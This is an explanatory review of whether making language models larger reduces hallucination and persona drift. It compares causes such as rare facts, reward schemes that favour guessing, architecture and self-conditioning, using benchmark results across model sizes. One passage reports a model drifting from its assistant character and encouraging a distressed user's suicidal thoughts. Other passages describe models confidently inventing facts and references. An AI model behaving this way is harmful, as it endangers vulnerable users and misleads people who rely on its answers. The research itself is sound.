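# Does scaling language models reduce hallucination and identity drift, or do other causes dominate?

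## The two failures and the explanations to be compared

Large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, have two failures that matter to anyone who relies on them. They state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In long conversations, they also change or contradict the character they present, which is called identity drift or persona drift. For most of the past decade, developers improved these models by making them larger and training them on more text. Whether this will also fix the two failures depends on what causes them, and several of the causes that researchers propose have little to do with size.

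### How a model writes

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in all the text it can currently see, its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of them, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the context and starts the next step. In symbols, a model with parameters θ gives a text x₁ … xₙ the probability

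p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁; θ) × p(x₂ | x₁; θ) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁; θ).

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and "model size" means how many there are. They stay the same for every user, while the context differs between conversations. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, so a mistake in the third reply becomes part of the input to the fourth.

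Most current models use a design called the transformer, which is built around a mechanism called attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes attention as helping a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. For each new token, attention divides a fixed total of weight among the earlier tokens.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no fixed manner. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its research, points out that this text has no true-or-false labels, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Many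 models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers sell these as reasoning or thinking models.

Post-training also gives a model its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that a base model can play many characters by predicting what each might say, and that post-training teaches it to play a particular one, the helpful AI Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) similarly describes a chat with an AI product as a chat with something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

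A language model's parameters hold no information about events after its training ended or about a company's private files. Retrieval fills these gaps without changing the parameters. A search program fetches documents or stored records and adds them to the context before the model answers.

### Hallucination and identity drift

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. "I don't know" would have been an abstention rather than an error, and hallucination scores depend on how abstentions are counted. Some false statements fall outside the definition, such as invented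 events in a short story that a user requested.

Identity drift is change during a conversation in the character, traits or self-description that a model presents. "Identity" here means habits of response and ways of talking, which researchers usually track with questionnaires, and doesn't imply consciousness. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model moved away from its Assistant character over the conversation and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

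Researchers measure drift from different starting points. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as divergence from an assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measures it from the personality the provider specified. A model with no assigned role can still drift from its own earlier answers. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposal for judging whether AI systems keep a stable identity, separates changes in tone, in the model's position on a question, and in its job in the conversation, as when a tutor turns into a confidant.

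A model that invents a past for itself can show both failures at once. In one part of *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots answer 36 personal questions without giving them a persona. One reply described a treasured childhood memory of building sandcastles with siblings on a family beach holiday. No such holiday took place, so the statement is a hallucination. It is also identity drift, because the model speaks as a person with siblings rather than as an AI assistant. The example is debatable, since the instructions told each model to share its thoughts with a "partner", which comes close to inviting it to play a part, and the same statement would be correct from a persona whose description included that holiday. The two failures are usually easier to separate. A model can give a wrong birthday in a consistent voice,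 or turn from patient to flippant without saying anything false.

### Five explanations

The oldest suspicion is that the model is too small or was trained on too little data. A model has limited capacity, and if it cannot represent a pattern, it will get that pattern wrong however long it trains. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "completely out of", such a model makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "she" or "he". If both are equally common, its choice between "her mind" and "his mind" will be wrong at least half the time.

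Rare facts are a separate difficulty within this explanation. Einstein's birthday appears all over the training text, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, and no pattern links people to their birthdays. For arbitrary facts of this kind Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

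where s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data. With a hundred million examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms take off about two percentage points, which leaves a floor near 18% if δ is close to zero. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. More parameters should therefore help with facts and patterns that recur, while facts that appear once need more data or an outside source. The floor also applies only to models that keep their probabilities in line with the training data, and a post-trained model can get below it by abstaining. On identity drift this explanation has less to offer, beyond the expectation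 that a larger model will keep track of a detailed persona for longer.

Kalai and colleagues put more weight on what happens after pretraining. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests. If a wrong answer instead lost t/(1 − t) points, answering would raise the expected score only when p exceeded t; at t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. On this view, a larger model has fewer gaps in its knowledge but still guesses where they remain, whereas changing the rewards should alter its behaviour at any size. OpenAI adds that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its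 limits. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

Rewards may also make a model's character less stable. *The Narrative Continuity Test* attributes drift partly to tuning on human preferences, which favours replies that please the user now over replies that are consistent with what the model said many turns earlier. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* relays another possible explanation, that post-training never defined the Assistant coherently, so the model fills in the character from its training data.

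Other researchers blame the architecture, meaning the design of the network and the way it generates text. In pretraining the model continues text that people wrote, but in use, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes, it continues its own earlier tokens, so errors can accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, t steps in a row succeed with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from this simplification in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. At 99% per step, a hundred steps all succeed 37% of the time. A larger model may raise p and so delay errors, but they return in a longer text. For identity drift, the suspected cause is attention. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites the hypothesis that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. *The Narrative Continuity Test* adds that these systems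 keep no persistent record of who they are.

Kalai and colleagues dispute that architecture is the root cause of hallucination. Their proof does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, although they acknowledge that a particular architecture can add errors. Settling the question would require changing the architecture while holding size and training fixed.

A simpler possibility is that the model has no source for the answer. A model can't answer a question about last week's board meeting from text written before it, however many parameters it has. Similarly, if a persona is described in two lines that don't mention its school years, a model asked about them must either decline or make something up. If so, adding documents to the context should help a great deal, provided they contain the answer and the model uses them. New rewards could teach the model to admit that it doesn't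 know, which would prevent a false statement but wouldn't supply the missing information.

The last explanation is feedback within the conversation. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of a model's own past mistakes on its later output self-conditioning. They reason that a model is trained to continue its context in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Choi and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with character. Once a model has invented a detail about itself, the detail stays in the conversation, and the model may treat it as a credible source about who it is. In this way, the beach holiday could lead the model to invent a mother, a home town and a fear of water.

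The feedback and architecture explanations both predict more failures in longer conversations, so they are easy to confuse. The risk of error stays the same at each step if errors merely accumulate, but rises if the model conditions on its own errors. A long context might also impair the model regardless of its content. Sinha and colleagues separate these possibilities by changing only the share of wrong answers in the conversation history and keeping its length fixed. Correcting the history should restore some of the lost accuracy if self-conditioning is the cause, but not if length alone is. We can't infer much about the effect of model size from either prediction, because a larger model makes fewer errors to begin with but may also follow its context more closely, including any bad examples.

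The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Explanation | More parameters | Different training, same size | Relevant documents in the context | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity and rare facts | Fewer errors on recurring facts, little change on facts that appear once or never; somewhat steadier persona | More text about a rare fact helps; new rewards only change how often the model abstains | Large gain on facts, since the answer need not come from the parameters | Little change in hallucination; small models lose track of a persona sooner |
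| Training that rewards guessing | Fewer gaps in knowledge, but still a guess at most of those that remain | Large change: more abstention, and a steadier character if rewards stop favouring instant approval | Gain where the documents hold the answer, guesses elsewhere | Little change in hallucination; more accommodation to the user |
| Architecture | Fewer errors per step, with the same failure in longer texts | Little change | Gain on facts; long documents may weaken the persona instruction | Both failures grow, even if the earlier text is free of errors |
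| Missing sources | No gain on facts outside the training data | More abstention, no new correct answers | Large gain on facts and on persona details | No change while the documents stay in the context |
| Feedback within the conversation | No dependable gain | Gain if the model learns to correct or disregard its earlier errors | Partial gain, since earlier errors stay in the context | Both failures grow if the earlier text contains errors or inventions, and much less if it does not |

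### Why size needs a within-family comparison

The column on parameters is the hardest to test fairly, because large and small models rarely differ in size alone. Suppose a company replaces a chatbot of 7 billion parameters with one of 400 billion and sees fewer false statements. The new model may store more facts, but it may also be newer, with more training text and with post-training that rewards abstention. The company cannot tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed. This problem has grown worse recently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Developers also make small models by distillation, training a "student" to imitate the outputs of a stronger and usually larger "teacher". The student may pick up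 its teacher's tendency to guess or abstain, and its score then reflects the teacher's training as well as its own size.

A within-family comparison, between models of different sizes from one developer's series, reduces the problem, assuming the models share most of their training recipe. Choi and colleagues could do this with Llama 3.1, which comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Sinha and colleagues could do it with Qwen3, in four sizes from 4 to 32 billion. GPT models are of little use for this because OpenAI does not publish their sizes.

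The method has limits. A family offers three or four sizes at most, too few to show the shape of a trend, and a developer may distil the smaller models from the largest or train them on different amounts of text. Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. Mixtral models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Choi and colleagues classified them by those active parameters, 13 and 39 billion. They also pooled the open models into small, medium and large groups, but the large group contained only Llama 3.1 405B. A difference between that group and the others could come from Llama's training as easily as from its size, so comparing the three Llama models with one another gives stronger evidence.

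## Scoring hallucination across model sizes

A larger model can answer more questions correctly and still be no better at declining the ones it can't answer. Whether that counts as less hallucination depends on how hallucination is scored. Much of the recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

### Three scores from one set of answers

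*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models get no documents or search tool, so they have to answer from their parameters. They are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

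Another model then sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value, that is an abstention. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the three scores are:

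accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Because it excludes correct answers, it can be very different from how often a user sees a wrong answer.

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1 − t) points equals one when t is 0.5, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues also consider a penalty of half a point, which would lower the threshold to a one-in-three chance of being right. Either way, a program that declined every question would score zero. Only three of the 36 models they tested in 2025 scored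 above zero, so such a program would have ranked fourth.

In the 2025 results, the models ranked differently on accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. GPT-5 at high effort and xAI's Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore got about 49 wrong and Grok 4 about 39, for net scores near −10 and 0. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its net score of roughly −6 was better than GPT-5's.

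In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to v1.1 of the test. It removed the old public questions and those that had become too easy for current models, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard page, says these changes alone lower most models' scores, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first version with a net score of 4.8, and the current leader has 67 on v1.1. Because the v1.1 questions are harder, the 62-point difference probably understates the progress.

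### What a low hallucination rate is worth

As of December 2026, the leader is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, Max, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. It didn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 divided by 21). The leaderboard rounds its figures, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

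Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, at 4% each, followed by Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives its accuracy on the benchmark's public questions as 7.07%. In the company's own tests, its hallucination rate was also 7.07%, close to the leaderboard's figure, and its net score was 0.50. At these rates, LFM3-1.7B would get about 71 of 1,000 questions right and 66 wrong, and would decline or only partly answer the other 863.

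| | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score | Correct share of all right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about 87% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 7% | about 7% | 7% | 0.5 | about 52% |
| A program that always declines | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | no answers |

The small model, LFM3, has a far lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2, but when it answers, it is wrong nearly half the time, compared with about one time in eight for Claude. Claude's hallucination rate also covers only the hardest fifth of the test, while LFM3's covers almost all of it, including many questions that Claude answered correctly.

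LFM3 makes fewer errors than Claude, but no penalty for errors makes it the best choice among Claude, LFM3 and a program that declines every question. If each wrong answer loses k points, Claude scores 79 − 12k and LFM3 scores about 7.1 − 6.6k, so LFM3 does better than Claude only if k is above about 13. At that penalty both models score around −80, while the program that declines every question scores 0. For a user who has already ruled out Claude, LFM3 beats declining every question only if k is below about 1.1.

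Abstention is more useful when another source can supply the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models which know little but rarely guess may suit systems that can pass questions to a search tool. In Liquid AI's tests, search raised LFM3's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, from 7.2% to 13.9%.

Even Artificial Analysis does not rely on the net score in its overall ranking of models. Its Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the "non-hallucination" rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. If the index adds the weighted percentages without further adjustment, the program that always declines gets 5 of the 15 available points, LFM3 gets a little over 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 10. A buyer who wants few false statements per question asked would do better to look up the percentage of wrong answers,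 or calculate it from accuracy and the net score.

### Open models of known size

Comparisons by size rely on open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. Among these, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with size, but the hallucination rate does not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and its 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super both had better net scores than other models of similar or greater size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the benchmark, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because it guessed less. The Llama model's hallucination rate was 51%, among the lowest at the time.

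These are not within-family comparisons, but they do establish that the parameter count is a poor guide to how often a model guesses.

The hallucination rate can also stay flat even when a larger model makes fewer false statements. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, making 40 false statements. A larger model that knows 60 answers and also guesses wrongly on half of the rest makes 20. Both have a hallucination rate of 50% on the questions they don't know, but the larger one misleads its users half as often. We would expect this pattern if scale added knowledge without changing the tendency to guess.

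Liquid AI's October 2026 comparison offers newer figures for six small models. All of them answered the public questions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 | 9.1% | 15.6% | −5.0 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 | 8.8% | 46.3% | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 | 15.7% | 86.4% | −57.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.0 | 9.8% | 27.9% | −15.3 |
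| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 | 13.2% | 47.4% | −28.0 |

The two Qwen3.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, allow a comparison within one model family. The 9B model has a much lower hallucination rate than the 4B model, but its accuracy is also slightly lower. Judging from the figures, the 4B model gave a definite right or wrong answer to about 88% of the questions, and 18% of those answers were correct. The 9B model gave a definite answer to about 54%, and 24% of those were correct. By answering more questions, the 4B model had many more chances to be right by luck, so accuracy isn't a pure measure of knowledge either. The gap in accuracy is only two and a half points, small enough to be partly chance.

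Size explains little of the rest of the table. LFM3-1.7B has about a third fewer parameters than its predecessor, LFM2.5-2.6B, and a hallucination rate less than a sixth as high. Two earlier Liquid AI models, LFM2-8B-A1B and LFM2.5-8B-A1B, both have 8 billion total parameters. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, which reproduces the company's model card, reports that the hallucination rate fell from 93% to 37% from the first to the second, while accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%. The newer model had more pretraining, learned to reason before answering and went through large-scale reinforcement learning. Because those changes came together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

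### Earlier reports that larger models do worse

Some older studies found that larger models were less truthful, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), has more than 800 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Larger models generally gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones, as Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* recounts. They had probably learned the misconceptions better, along with everything else.

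In 2022 a group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, offering up to $100,000 for the best example of a task on which larger models do worse. No entry qualified for the first or second prize, but eleven won third prizes of $5,000. Later work found that performance on some of the tasks fell with size and then recovered in still larger models, though Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers, cautioned that this didn't happen on all of them. The decline on TruthfulQA also doesn't appear on AA-Omniscience, where accuracy rises with size.

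*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared earlier and later models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and counted wrong answers separately from evasions. The early models often avoided questions, while the later ones avoided fewer and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. The later models tended to be both larger and more heavily tuned to follow instructions, so we can't tell from this result how much of the change was due to size. Results for LFM3-1.7B and the two Gemini 4 models have since shown that a recent model can avoid guessing on most of the questions it can't answer correctly.

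### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can study guessing separately from knowledge by asking models about things that nobody could know. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 concepts: 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 named entities, such as festivals, elections and battles. They tested 23 models on all or part of the collection.

Their program made terms by replacing half the words in a real one with words from other terms or with blends of two words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". It made entities by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word or phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared there. A few real concepts may have remained. They checked a sample of 2,260 with a web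 search, which flagged 4.6% as real, but leaving these out changed no result by more than about one percentage point.

They asked about each concept in several ways. In existence prompts, they asked directly whether it was real. In meaning, date and place prompts, they asked what it is, when it began or where it happened, which assumes that it exists. For some terms, they also asked where the name came from, how the concept is applied and how it relates to other concepts.

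The hallucination rate here is the share of responses that do not abstain. No answer about an invented concept can be correct, so c is zero and AA-Omniscience's formula would give much the same number. The exception is the existence prompt, where "no" is correct but scored as an abstention. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

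Six models of similar size (7 to 12 billion parameters) answered questions about the full collection. Their average hallucination rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, with Qwen 2.5 7B at 9% and Mistral 7B at 34%. Across all six, 16% of responses to existence prompts and 33% of responses to meaning prompts were hallucinations. So a model may correctly deny that a concept exists when asked directly, but explain it in detail when the question assumes it exists.

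To measure the effect of size, Jung and Gonen tested five Qwen 3 models and two Llama models on 1,060 of the terms and 1,200 of the entities. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, with the mean of all eight columns at the end.

| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Terms: place | Entities: existence | Entities: meaning | Entities: date | Entities: place | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
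| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8 | 22.8 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 24.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 8.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
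| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 | 21.7 |

On questions about where an invented event took place, Qwen 3 improves from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then worsens to 43% at 32 billion. The 32B model does worse than the 14B model on all eight kinds of prompt, and worse than the smallest model on three of them. Llama worsens from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion on the same place questions, and the larger model is worse on every other kind of prompt except those asking whether a term exists.

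The extra parameters may not have caused the rise. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B months apart and changed the post-training in between. The Qwen 3 models also differ in more than size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 32B model went through several stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, while the models from 14B down learned mainly by distillation from larger ones. The jump occurs between 14B and 32B, where the training method changes. The steady improvement from 1.7B to 14B is therefore better evidence about size than the reversal at 32B, and it suggests that larger models guess less.

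Part of Llama 3.1 8B's low hallucination rate may simply be reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen also asked eight of the models about common real concepts, and the models that abstained best, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, tended to decline more of these questions too. This check did not include Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 3 32B, so we don't know whether those models, which hallucinate more, also answer more real questions.

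Further training can greatly raise or lower the hallucination rate without changing a model's size. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47% of prompts about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 76%, compared with 67% for the original. SaulLM 7B, a legal version of Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 90% of prompts about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral. Training a model in a field evidently doesn't guarantee that it will detect made-up terms from that field.

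Models that reason before they answer also had high rates. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, hallucinated on 5% of existence prompts about entities but 80% of place prompts. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had rates of 15% and 64%. At the medium setting, GPT-OSS 20B's rate on place prompts fell to 68%, and Jung and Gonen conclude that more reasoning does not in itself increase hallucination. The evidence for this is thin, because responses at the medium setting often ran out of space before reaching an answer. Only 52% of responses to the place prompts about entities finished, and the 68% covers just those. The full rate could be anywhere from 35% to 83%, depending on what the unfinished responses would have contained. So few responses finished at the high setting that Jung and Gonen left it out.

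Google's proprietary models improved on some prompts but not on others. On place questions about entities, the hallucination rate was 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On questions about the meaning of invented terms, the rate among the four was lowest for the oldest Flash model (33%) and highest for the newest (42%).

All these rates probably understate how many false statements the models made, because an abstention can contain some. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining responses and found false information in 17% of them. Asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, then made up a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

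Few people ask about invented concepts, but many ask about obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstain on invented concepts with how often they abstain on rare real ones, which appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and type of concept, the correlation was 0.78. The correlation between abstention on invented concepts and on common ones, which appear at least 500 times, was only 0.31. A model that readily explains an invented disease is therefore also likely to answer questions about a real disease it has barely seen in training.

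## Testing more parameters and more data: factual recall

Larger open models answer more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, even where they guess just as readily as smaller ones. The main argument for scale is therefore that it improves factual recall. Some researchers study recall by comparing existing models, which vary widely in size but whose training data is hidden. Others train small models on facts they have chosen, so they can change the size or the data separately.

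### Asking models for academic references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate of how much model size and data each contribute to factual recall. They asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy", with 8.6 million scholarly works, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references.

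The checking service SourceVerify searched for each reference in scholarly databases and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. It then gave the reference a score, which rose with each field that matched and fell with each that contradicted the record. Another model, Kimi K2, scored the reference's relevance to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gives the quality of recall, from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors tested it against the judgement of human reviewers. Its results matched theirs on 94% of 301 ratings. It never passed a fabricated reference as real, though it failed to confirm 17 real ones.

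The prompt required the models to give the list without commentary. A model that could recall fewer than ten references would tend to invent the rest, so better recall in this test also means fewer false statements. SourceVerify fully verified 72% of the references from Llama 3.1 405B and could not verify 13%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 30% and 42%. The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

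Smith and colleagues then fitted a formula to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public database. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P must be in billions, since counting individual parameters would put every score close to 1. The table gives the formula's predicted quality for three model sizes.

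| Topic | Scholarly works | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | about 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| School dropout | 19,413 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Larger models do better on every topic, but going from 8 to 405 billion parameters adds 0.55 on climate change and only 0.31 on the rarest topic. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that scaling tends to help mostly with frequent facts.

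In the formula, increasing the number of parameters tenfold adds 1.48 to the sum inside σ. S would have to grow by a factor of 10^(1.48/0.46), or roughly 1,600, to add as much. A 405-billion-parameter model reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 780 works, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 220,000. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million, far more than any topic in the study has.

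Repeating a fact in the training text may still have a substantial effect. A new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts and only sometimes repeats old ones, so S grows much faster than the number of times a model sees any particular reference.

### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues base the shape of the formula on an account of how a network stores facts, in which each fact corresponds to a direction in an N-dimensional space. When there are more facts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading out one fact then also picks up traces of the others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves this interference.

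A fact's own signal grows with f, the number of times the training text mentions it. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise:

fᵇ > 1/√N,

where b is a positive constant. More parameters provide more dimensions and lower the noise for all facts at once, whereas more mentions strengthen the signal of one fact. If N grows as a power of P and f as a power of S, the signal-to-noise ratio is a product of powers of P and S. The logarithm of a product is a sum, hence the two logarithms added together inside σ.

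The account predicts that larger models will recall work that is less famous. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This result fits the account, but it would also fit any theory in which rare facts are harder to learn. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with this curve but don't rule out others, and that they could not test the assumed power laws separately.

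### How much the formula leaves out

Across the 384 combinations of model and topic, model size accounts for 42% of the variance in quality, and topic frequency accounts for another 18%. Differences between model families account for part of the remaining variance, which is about 40%.

| Family | Quality of recall, by billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama | 1: 0.08; 8: 0.32; 70: 0.61 (version 3.1) or 0.45 (version 3.3); 405: 0.64 (base model) or 0.70 (fine-tuned) |
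| Mistral | 24: 0.31; 123: 0.36; 250: 0.56 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 8: 0.05; 14: 0.23; 32: 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 | 4: 0.08; 12: 0.11; 27: 0.22 |

Recall generally improves with size within each family, which is better evidence for an effect of size than a trend across developers. But Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Qwen3 32B, a model four times its size. Smith and colleagues report a gap of up to 0.23 between models of equal size, but their scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models differ by 0.27. Switching to a larger model from another family might therefore not improve recall.

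Rare topics remain difficult even for the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the dropout topic would require about 50 trillion parameters, while the printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are imprecise. Changing the first coefficient by its standard error of 0.09 moves the result from 33 trillion to as little as 18 trillion or as much as 66 trillion. Both figures also rely on extending the curve to at least 80 times the size of the largest model used to fit it. The rarest topic is an extreme test because a model has to name ten relevant works when the database contains only 32.

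The study is correlational. Smith and colleagues did not change the size or training data of any model, and larger models often have better training data too. S also only approximates what the models saw in training, because the developers' training text is not available to count. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) avoids this problem by training its own models and counting how often each fact appears in their training text.

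### Facts that no model can work out

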